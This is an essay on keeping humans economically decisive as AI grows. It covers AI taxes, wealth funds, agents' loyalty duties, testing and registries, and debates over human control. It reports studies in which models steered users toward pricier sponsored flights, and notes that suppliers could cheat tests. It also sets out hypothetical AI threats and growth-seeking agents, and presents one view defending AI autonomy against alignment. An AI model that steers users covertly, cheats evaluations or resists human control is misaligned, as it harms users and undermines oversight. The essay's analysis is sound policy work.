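A tax collected where people use AI is harder for AI companies to escape by moving. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage charge on tokens, which the AI company would pay to the government of the customer's country. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a Greek customer $1 would owe Greece 10 cents, even if the model ran in Texas. Countries without AI companies of their own would thus get some of the revenue.

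Companies would have a reason to underreport their tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the companies' counts against the providers' own records. If that failed, the government would charge for the average number of tokens such a model uses, as Norway has taxed oil at a standard price to stop companies from understating theirs. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. For now only the last method would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the others. A company that ran an open model on its own computers could avoid the checks.

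A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumption. An AI agent that bought services from another agent for business would pay no tax on them. Irwin and colleagues exempt these purchases so as not to discourage investment, and they limit their proposal to a stage at which people are still the main consumers. But with this exemption, the tax would cover less and less of the economy as the human share of spending fell. People would pay much of it through higher prices and get it back as public spending. The tax could protect workers who lost their jobs, but it would transfer little from AI-held wealth.

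No such tax had become law in the United States by late 2026. In August three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 per cent, and the money would pay for jobs in construction and care. The official unemployment rate is an unreliable trigger because it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work.

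Even a revenue tax that reached every sale would be small relative to wealth. At a rate of 3 per cent, a company worth $1 trillion with $100 billion in revenue would pay $3 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of its value. If AI systems owned the company and couldn't pass the tax on to customers, an annual transfer of that size would hold the human share at 6 per cent with a gap of 5 points.

Governments also disagree about what to tax. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) what would count as one robot. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on new data centres, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Data centres are easier to find than tokens, but owners could avoid the tax by building new ones abroad.

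### Public wealth funds

A government that owns shares in AI companies benefits from their growth without having to tax it. Norway and Alaska have invested oil money in a similar way. Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, currently put at 3 per cent a year. Alaska's fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 per resident, and that year's dividend was $1,000 each. Alaska withdraws about 5 per cent of the fund's average value a year for dividends and public services.

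Because of these withdrawals, a public fund would grow more slowly than an AI system that earned the same return and spent nothing. Norway's fund would fall behind by about 3 percentage points a year, and Alaska's by 5. Such a fund therefore keeps its share only if the government spends as little as the AI owners do or keeps adding new money. Still, it can protect most of a country's people, including those who would never have bought stock. Those people depend on politicians to keep paying them, as Alaska's halved dividend showed in 2016.

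The most ambitious proposal in the United States is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would take half the shares of large AI companies and put them in a fund. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the bill would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, and that the fund would make annual payments to Americans. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. FastDemocracy lists the bill as referred to a Senate committee, with no vote recorded.

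Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas this bill would take shares from private owners. He also objects that the government would regulate, investigate and buy from companies it partly owned. This conflict of interest could be serious, because a government that depended on AI dividends might hesitate to recall a profitable agent that harmed its users.

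National funds also protect only the people of countries that have assets to put in them. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, asked two ministries to study an AI fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). The government had not said how it would pay for it. Most of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese. If the fund had to buy their shares at the market price, it would give Malaysians a better investment but would not create new wealth for them.

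### Giving everyone capital

A government can also give the shares to people directly, which makes it harder for a later government to take them back. The United States has adopted a small version of this. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At an annual return of 7 per cent, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. Elon Musk has promised to add one share in SpaceX, worth about $150, for every child in the country, according to TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating*.

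Russia tried capital grants on a far larger scale. From 1992 it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many were desperate for cash and sold their vouchers, often for less than $20, and a few buyers built up large holdings. Something similar happened to the samurai's bonds. If people sold their grants to other people, wealth would become concentrated but the human share would stay the same, whereas if they sold to AI systems and spent the proceeds, the human share would fall as well.

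Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might have to limit how fast people can spend such assets, much as Americans can't withdraw their social security pensions while they are young. A grant that nobody could sell would protect most people for much longer, but it would also prevent someone with a sick child from selling it to pay for treatment.

### Promises by AI companies

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for instance more than 1 per cent of the world economy. The promise needs no new law, and it costs the company little when made because such profits are unlikely.

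In October 2026, Anthropic made a related commitment based on shares instead of profits. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5 per cent of the company's shares, which might make large donations to non-profits or payments to particular groups of people. The stake could grow, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the company's filing for a stock market listing. The board may add up to 2 per cent each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. If the price rose 100-fold, the company would pass 11 milestones and the fund could own about 24 per cent, assuming that the board always added the maximum and the company issued no other shares.

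A stake that rises in value with the company is a sensible defence against a growth gap, but nobody outside the company has a right to it. Anthropic owns the fund, its board decides whether to add shares, and until the board approves a governance structure it also decides who receives the money. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the initial 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion, or about $6 for each person in the world. The fund is a source of altruistic demand, so it protects the people the board chooses to help. Competition also weakens voluntary promises, because a rival that gives no shares away has more to offer investors and staff.

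### Reserving ownership for humans

A law could also keep AI-owned wealth at zero, however large the growth gap might have been, by allowing only humans, or entities with human beneficiaries, to hold assets. American law already has much the same effect, and Ohio's bill would make the ban explicit.

Many countries have similar rules about foreigners. The Philippines reserves land for its citizens and for companies that are at least 60 per cent Filipino-owned. Foreigners soon found Filipinos willing to hold land for them, and lending one's name for this purpose has been a crime since 1936. An AI system with access to money could likewise pay someone to hold its assets. To detect such arrangements, a government would have to know who really benefits from each company, but in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their ultimate owners. Legislators would also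 need exceptions for harmless cases, such as a charity for stray dogs, which has no human beneficiaries in the ordinary sense.

Countries might compete over this rule too. If Salib and Goldstein are right that some AI systems would work better if they were paid, a country that let those systems own property could draw business away from one that didn't.

Human-only ownership does more than the other measures to preserve the human share on paper, but it does the least for people who own nothing. It protects people who already own capital, and even they might keep only legal title if AI managers decided how much to pay them. A minimum payout would help, but the owners would also need the power to dismiss the managers.

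## What would make AI agents answer to the people who pay for them?

People who keep their money can still pay for agents that work for someone else. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a flight, and two flights suit her equally well. One costs $500 and pays the agent's supplier nothing. The other costs $900 and pays the supplier a 10 per cent commission. If the agent books the second flight, she loses $400 so that the supplier can earn $90. The threat of losing her business discourages this only if she can tell what happened and switch to another supplier.

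Wu, Liu and colleagues tested almost exactly this case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). They had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines, and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour those airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, but 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it 28 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83 per cent. Newer models may behave differently.

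Customers can defend themselves with a simple request. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, but only 1.0 per cent of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. This defence works only if the user knows to ask and the agent consults her before booking.

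Most people don't notice that they need a defence against AI agents that promote sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. People who used a search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. Those who talked to an AI agent that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2 per cent of the time, and the vast majority did not detect the promotion.

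Companies describe their current advertising as more restrained than this. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show adverts below its answers to some users, and Anthropic promises to keep adverts out of Claude. Companies can change these policies, so there is a case for a legal duty.

### Duties of loyalty

American law requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship, as Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. For example, someone hired to buy paintings for a collector may take a gallery's money for choosing its pictures only if the collector knows and agrees. Otherwise a court can make the buyer hand the money over. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents owe a duty of care, and that principals must in return cover the costs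 of agents who stay within their authority.

Fiduciary duties are legal duties that apply where one person has to rely on another's expertise and could easily be exploited. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a patient, who can't judge a doctor's advice and so needs the law to make the doctor put the patient's interests first.

An AI agent can't owe such a duty, because it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. It may also have no self-interest in the commission. Kolt notes that self-interest is the main cause of trouble with human agents, while evidence of it in AI agents is limited but growing. The supplier wants the $90, so the duty has to bind the supplier.

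Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for suppliers, advertisers and others who influence an agent while its user believes she alone controls it. They can exert this influence through the system prompt, which users normally don't see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions in that prompt could breach the loyalty the law expects of a human agent.

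A duty of loyalty would cover the hidden commission, so the supplier would have to obtain the woman's informed consent or have the agent recommend the $500 flight. But if a line in the terms of service counted as consent, the duty would achieve little. Even clear labels may not be enough, since Salvi and colleagues found that marking books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the agent's influence. A stricter rule would require the agent to recommend whatever it would have recommended without the commission.

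Legislators have begun to propose such duties. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act to collect comments before formally introducing it. Under the draft, agents would owe fiduciary duties to consumers. For example, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in the interests of customers who shopped through it, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, which tracks state legislation, lists a 2025 North Carolina bill that would create a duty of loyalty.

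Consumer law already covers part of the problem. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that British regulators have said that this law applies to AI agents and that businesses should consider how to disclose any commercial interests behind a recommendation. This is closer to a duty of honesty than a duty of loyalty, because a supplier could disclose the commission and still have its agent recommend the $900 flight.

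### Registering agents

Legal duties cannot be enforced if nobody can find the party that owes them. The woman may have downloaded the booking agent from a company that no longer answers email, and that agent may have passed her request to three others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests requiring every agent that makes a contract to be registered to an identified person or organisation that would be legally accountable for whatever the agent does.

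*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the party responsible for it, the data it can use and how independently it acts. In return, the responsible party would receive certain legal protections as an incentive to register.

Registration could also keep a company from blaming a subordinate agent. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Arbel and colleagues would remove that defence for their proposed AI-run companies, and anything done with a company's digital certificate would count as the company's own act. If a booking agent let a second agent pay for a flight and the second agent paid twice, investigators could trace the digital signatures to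 the company.

This would catch suppliers that disappear. It would also stop a supplier with terrible reviews from relaunching the same agent under a new name, if the registry showed who was behind both. However, a supplier that collects commissions could register like any other. A company that can be held accountable may also have no money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable if they had left the company with too little capital.

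A compulsory register needs some way to exclude agents that aren't on it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions making transactions with unregistered agents illegal. EU law requires registration for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, but not for those used to book travel. The EU has postponed the law's requirements for these high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Warner's draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents, partly to stop people from giving personal information to unsafe ones, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

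### Testing on behalf of consumers

One expensive booking doesn't prove that an agent steered its customer, since a cheaper flight may have sold out a minute earlier. Testing would catch steering that no single customer could detect, because a thousand bookings can reveal a pattern. It would also improve targeting accuracy, which selection for helpful agents depends on.

Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, but that demand doesn't always cover the cost of producing it. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to test booking agents properly, and the results would save 5 million travellers $20 each. The testing is worth $100 million, but no traveller would pay more than $20 for it. Many could benefit without paying, because buyers can tell their friends, newspapers can report which agent won, and suppliers may improve their agents for everyone.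 If only 20,000 people pay $20 each, the tester earns $400,000 and has to close.

Others could pay for evaluations of AI agents, but some of them have conflicts of interest. Many comparison websites earn commissions themselves. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit founded in 1936, avoids such conflicts by refusing advertising and buying the products it tests. Germany's government founded a similar organisation, Stiftung Warentest, in 1964 and supported it with public money.

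Booking agents are harder to test than washing machines because their recommendations can vary with the customer. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64.1 per cent of the time and to poorer ones 48.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 62 percentage points. A tester who always posed as a poorer customer, such as a student, would therefore miss much of the steering towards sponsored flights. Suppliers might also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Testers would need to look like ordinary customers and repeat the tests whenever a supplier updated its agent.

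The tests can also give wrong results. Maier and colleagues at first found that models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7 per cent of the time, whereas the original results implied about 65 per cent. The figure was wrong because the model meant to classify the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict. A consumer magazine that made the same mistake would have reported that the agents were almost entirely honest.

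A regulator, or the company itself, could use access to an agent's instructions to measure steering more directly. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) gave simulated travellers the same travel offer twice, once with a message from a model that knew about the commission and once with a plain description. One simulated traveller accepted 7.7 more offers per 100 after the sales message, and another accepted 3.5 more. Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect across all bookings would probably be smaller, and nobody has checked whether real travellers respond in the same way. Still, the method separates steering from good advice, which companies cannot do with their usual measure, the number of people who book.

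Researchers have also begun to test agents' loyalty directly. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, which ran in April 2026, includes 40 scenarios about an agent's duties to a consumer. The law professor Mark Bartholomew has proposed independent audits and "algorithmic nutrition labels", according to National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* Such labels would show test results to people who wouldn't look them up.

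### Changing agents

A customer who learns that her agent is disloyal may still keep it. After three years, it has her passport details, her frequent-flyer numbers and a record that she gets migraines on early flights. Suppose that teaching a new agent all this would take her ten hours, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Switching is then worthwhile only if she expects the old agent to cost her more than $300 in overpriced tickets over the time she would otherwise keep using it. If she could transfer everything in ten minutes, the threshold would be $5.

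Portability, the right to take one's data and history to a competitor, would therefore work against suppliers that rely on customers being stuck. One precedent is a 1996 American law that required landline companies to let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed provider. Regulators later extended this requirement to mobile phones, and Goodman credits the extension with increasing competition.

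An agent's memory is harder to transfer than a phone number. A list of past trips is easy to move, but the agent may have stored what it inferred about its user in a form that only its supplier's software can use. Since 2018, European law has given people the right to transfer data they have provided, but not the conclusions a company has drawn from it. Data that is easy to transfer is also easier to hand to a fraudster, so portability works better with a registry.

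Her new agent also needs access to the places where she shops. If the largest booking site admits only its own agent, her transferred history is of little use there. Warner's draft would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to maintain an interface for outside agents, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. But switching won't help her if every available agent steers its users towards purchases that earn it commissions. A rival that openly charged a fee instead could win her business only if she had reason to believe it was honest, such as independent test results.

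### A barrier around the agent economy

Loyal agents can still cause harm together. Suppose a false report of an airline strike reaches a million booking agents, and each tries to protect its user by immediately buying a seat on another airline. Prices soar, and people pay for thousands of flights they don't need. Automated trading is thought to have caused something similar in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes.

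Tomašev and colleagues propose controlling how permeable the boundary is between the agent economy and the human one, meaning how much events in each can affect the other. Agents could trade in their own currency, and regulators could limit its exchange for ordinary money, with people overseeing some of the exchanges. The currency would work a little like casino chips, which gamblers can bet freely but must exchange for cash before they can spend the money elsewhere. A barrier would contain the rush for seats if it stopped the agents from spending dollars before a person could step in.

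The currency could also settle conflicts between users. In an example by Tomašev and colleagues, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One person's agent gives way, and the other person's agent pays it in agent currency, which it can spend later on something its own user wants more. If everyone received the same amount, rich people could not simply outbid poor ones, though people with better agents might still get more for theirs.

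Tomašev and colleagues accept that a complete barrier would make the agent economy useless to people. Hotels and airlines, for example, want ordinary money. A partial barrier has drawbacks too. If every exchange above $1,000 had to wait an hour for approval, a stranded traveller could lose the last seat home if it cost $1,200. People would prefer agents that avoided the barrier, and countries without one would attract business. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective action problem, since no single company or government controls how permeable the barrier is. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default.

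A barrier could also weaken selection by human customers. Agents behind it would earn much of their currency from one another, and might earn it for things people don't want. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracing credit back along the chain, so that an agent earns more if its work contributed to a result that a user valued. This would help only if the user could judge the result. A barrier also wouldn't stop an airline from paying the supplier its commission in dollars, outside the agent economy.

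### Directing money that people already have

If all these measures worked, human money would have more influence over which agents spread. In the earlier example, serving people put an agent at a disadvantage once they supplied less than 20 per cent of its resources. If better information and easier switching doubled the reward for serving people, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

But none of the measures gives people more money to spend, except what they save by avoiding bad purchases. A man who can't afford a $500 flight gains nothing from an agent that refuses to sell him one for $900. A duty of loyalty also protects any principal, human or not. If AI systems could own companies, an agent working for one of those companies would have to serve it faithfully, even if that meant outbidding the woman for the last seat.

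## Does human demand need to stay decisive if AI agents value people?

A loyal agent can't buy a flight for someone who has no money, but an AI system with its own money could. If AI systems came to own much of the economy and some of them cared about people, those that did would be a source of altruistic demand. People's wants could then influence which agents spread, even if people paid for very little themselves.

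A little generosity from AI systems might be enough to keep everyone comfortable. If the economy grew a thousandfold and AI systems received nearly all the income, a thousandth of their income would equal everything the world earns today. Keeping agents generally useful to people would take much more. In the earlier example, serving people became a handicap once people supplied less than 20 per cent of an agent's resources and the other suppliers didn't care whether it served people. If people supplied 1 per cent, AI systems that rewarded service to people as strongly as people do would have to supply another 19 per cent. A few generous systems could therefore support everyone while selection still favoured agents that served someone else.

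People who relied on AI agents' support would also depend on those agents' priorities, as patients with neglected diseases depend on donors' priorities. An AI system that cared about a man's health might pay for his check-ups but not for the motorbike he wants.

### Copying the winners

People would not need charity if AI systems working for them could keep the human share from falling. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of all resources and people control the rest. The people can be treated as 99 groups, each as rich as those AI systems. If every group gains resources as effectively as the AI systems do, all hundred parties stay equal and people keep 99 per cent.

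This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that people can copy whatever works. If an AI system gets rich by buying chip factories, an AI system working for people can do the same and pay the profits into a human's account. The argument requires that for any strategy that gains an AI system lasting influence, a group of people with the same resources has an equivalent one. If so, the growth gap would be zero. People would not need to know yet what they wanted the resources for, since they could decide later.

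Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI systems but can't get them to pursue human goals, they can't use those systems to copy anyone. Three other failures come from human weakness. An AI system could threaten to release a plague that would kill people but not software, though the system might itself depend on fragile infrastructure. Someone could manipulate the people whose wishes an AI system follows. And it may be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others.

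Rivals may also be willing to do things that people are not. A group with 1 per cent of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it received half, and the other 99 per cent would gain nothing by making the same threat. Reckless agents could profit from technologies that risk a catastrophe, and AI systems with simple, explicit goals might find it easier to join forces. Even without such rivals, institutions could start to pursue ends of their own, or later generations could want different things. (Christiano also mentions that we may be living in a simulation, but he doesn't see why that would favour one side.)

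The last item on the list is that people spend money on themselves. If the AI systems devoted their entire 1 per cent to gaining future influence and people devoted only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI systems would account for about 9 per cent of the total devoted to it. Christiano thinks this is a one-time loss, because people who invest for the long term can keep pace from then on, like the family trust that saved as much as the AI systems did. A majority could also tax savers to regain some of the lost influence.

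Christiano believes the assumption is close enough to true to plan around, though not strictly true. He adds that a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying it. Wei Dai, who debated the essay with him, sees a conflict between obeying people and competing on their behalf. Dai argues that an AI system that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than one with no owner, and that the owner may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that the owner needn't choose the strategy and could instead tell the system to make money and keep the owner in control of the money.

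Another reader wondered how people would come to hold 99 per cent. If they had failed to solve alignment, he expected AI systems with other goals to end up with most of the resources. The argument is therefore most useful for a world where alignment mostly works and a few systems go wrong. It also applies only to the total held by humans, so the 99 groups could be 99 billionaires while everyone else has nothing to invest.

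### The cost of generosity

AI systems that give money to people have less left to invest. Suppose two systems start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one gives 2 per cent of its wealth to people every year. After 100 years, the system that gives will have 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of the other's wealth. The table shows how this percentage changes with the size and timing of the gifts.

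| Wealth given away each year | Size relative to the rival after 100 years of giving | If it gives only in the last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 2% | 13% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% |

*On Evolved Values* argues that people are free to spend their resources on things other than spreading their own kind, but they must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour. This applies even to someone who builds a useful bridge, if the bridge helps others' descendants more than their own. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which competition replaces fun, leisure and relationships with whatever wins. Bostrom suggests that only a single body able to control evolution could prevent this.

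The donor's relative wealth may not matter much to the recipients, though. If both systems earn 10 per cent a year and one gives away 2 per cent of its wealth each year, its yearly gifts will be about 1,800 times as large after a century, even though its rival will be much richer. People would suffer mainly if the rival used its greater wealth to outbid them for land or to change the law.

A generous AI system can also gather resources first and help people later. In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience, not selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Evolution has not worked like this because animals don't plan centuries ahead and can't pass on their goals reliably. Charitable foundations have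 a similar problem, since each new generation of staff brings its own values. An AI system that could copy its goals exactly would avoid this problem.

If this is right, selection would neither eliminate nor favour generosity, because a patient system could have any goals. One commenter doubted that systems with such stable goals would be efficient enough to survive against other designs. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three premises of Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

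Waiting also has two drawbacks that the table leaves out. A system that gives nothing for 90 years doesn't help people who need medicine in the meantime. And until it starts to give, people can't distinguish it from one that never will, so they can't reward it for its intentions.

### Values that seek only growth

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began by distinguishing human values from human work. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but according to the parents' values. Human values might similarly survive in a world where human labour was worthless, if AI systems worked on people's behalf.

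Carlsmith then distinguished two ways competition could still destroy what people care about. In an arms race, both sides waste money on weapons, and both would prefer a treaty. Better technology might make treaties easier to reach and enforce. The harder case is a rival that wants the race. Carlsmith imagined agents that value only growth and consuming resources, and called them locusts, a name he later regretted because it made them sound like pests. Such an agent might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. People could bargain even with an AI system that wanted only paperclips, because it would rather make the galaxy into paperclips than waste it, but they could not bargain with an agent that valued burning up the galaxy for its own sake.

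Agents like these would also supply the motive for production that is missing from stories about economies without consumers. An owner that valued growth for its own sake would have a reason to produce coal and iron endlessly, as in Tugan-Baranovsky's example.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to keep such agents from arising or becoming powerful. He finds this frightening too, because a government strong enough to stop anyone from ever building one could become a tyranny or end discovery and experiment. He also doubts that a world of growth-seekers would be entirely bleak, because they would have to be highly intelligent to win, and intelligence might bring consciousness.

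Whether they would win depends on how much caring about something else holds their rivals back. In the race to settle space, it may hold them back hardly at all. A probe must already carry a huge amount of data, and an instruction to create happy lives on arrival would add very little. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, and the side that cares about other things could then start using its resources for them.

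The outcome is less certain if the growth-seekers can take territory that others have already settled. One of Carlsmith's readers thought it about 80 per cent likely that defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, and concluded that leaving the growth-seekers unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

The argument about probes is weaker for an economy on Earth, where people need to eat while the race is still going on. But even here, owners in the economy of machines that build machines could support people with a little of the output and still grow almost as fast.

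An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, because companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that this depends on who has the money. If agents without experiences held most of the money, they could trade efficiently with each other and produce nothing of value to anyone who can enjoy it.

### Can competition produce kindness?

In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition among many AI systems might give them values much like ours, because harsh competition also produced friendship, curiosity and a sense of fairness in humans. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, and anger at cheats keeps cooperation from breaking down.

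He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that offers little variety. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. An AI lineage that dominated the market might likewise attract rivals designed to exploit its weaknesses.

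Millidge says his argument requires the parties to have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, ways to detect cheating, and repeated dealings in which they remember who kept their word. They must also be unable to work out every consequence in advance, because this inability is why people rely on rules such as "do not steal". He recognises that AI systems may not meet these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than the rest, merge instead of cooperating, or calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them.

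Several readers objected that the cooperation need not include people. Companies have reputations and honour contracts, but a world that contained only companies would be dead. Humans cooperate well with each other, but this has done little for most other species. A reply defending Millidge's view concedes that AI systems could cooperate without involving humans. Millidge's own conditions for cooperation also suggest that people could be left out. People who owned 1 per cent of the wealth and whose work nobody needed would not have roughly equal power, and they would have little to offer in trade.

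Another critic distinguished friendship from cooperation out of self-interest. A self-interested agent will betray its partners as soon as betrayal benefits it more. Only an agent that values people for their own sake, as a friend does, would be a dependable source of altruistic demand. Competition may have given humans real affection because they can't calculate every advantage, and AI systems might not have that limitation.

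### Are people entitled to stay in control?

Besides the question of whether people would get what they want, there is a moral dispute about whether their wants should decide. The simplest case for human control is that people built the economy and its AI systems, so they may decide what both are for. This is not very convincing as it stands, because most people alive today inherited the economy, and parents don't own the adults their children become.

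Consent and caution are better reasons to keep humans in control. Billions of people would have to live with a transfer of power to AI systems, and few of them have agreed to one. If they kept control for another fifty years, they could still hand it over then, but if they handed it over now, they might never get it back. Christiano also gives a reason to treat AI systems differently from children. He is fairly relaxed about future generations having different values, because every generation has given way to the next and he could easily have been born into a later one. He finds it much less clear when he should feel the same about AI.

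The opposing case starts from the claim that what a mind is made of does not matter morally. One defence of AI autonomy compares the usual aims of AI alignment to engineering human children who exist only to serve their parents. If such a child wanted something else, even something as harmless as collecting paperclips, the parents would have its preferences rewritten. Most people would find this horrifying. On this view, it is hard to see why the same treatment would be acceptable for future AI agents if they have rich preferences of their own.

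On this view, a fall in the human share can be acceptable if it happens peacefully, without violence, theft or an atmosphere too hot for people to survive in. The landed aristocracy is again the comparison, since many of its members grew richer while their class lost its dominance. The view also allows for granting AI systems freedoms gradually, because we know much less about how they will behave than about how children will.

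The definition of peace doesn't rule out AI systems outbidding a tenant for the land she lives on. They would have stolen nothing and broken no law, but she would lose her home. Someone who accepts a falling human share of the economy still has to decide whether people are owed a minimum of land, energy and income, whatever the market would give them.

The comparison with children also has limits. Nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, and a system trained to talk like a person might claim to have them whether or not it does. Unlike children, AI systems can also be copied. If a company started running a billion copies of one system overnight, and each copy had the same claim on resources as a person, it would redirect a large part of the world's wealth. We could owe AI systems decent treatment without owing every copy an equal share of resources.

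### Those who cannot pay

Human demand is a poor guide to what is good. It gives little weight to the poor and none to those who can never be customers, including people not yet born and nearly all animals.

Chickens show how badly a group can fare when other people's demand shapes it and it has no purchasing power of its own. People completely control chickens' reproduction and have bred them for the cheap meat and eggs that shoppers buy. This selection has worked very well for customers, but the results for the chickens include severe confinement and bodies that cause them chronic pain.

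This is a good reason not to treat human demand as the ultimate standard for how the economy should develop, but it doesn't show that AI demand would be better. Chickens couldn't pay AI systems either, so they would still depend on altruism, which some people already show by spending money on animals' behalf and voting for laws to protect them. AI systems that had most of the world's wealth and cared about chickens could do far more for them, but nobody selects agents for caring about chickens when customers want cheap meat.
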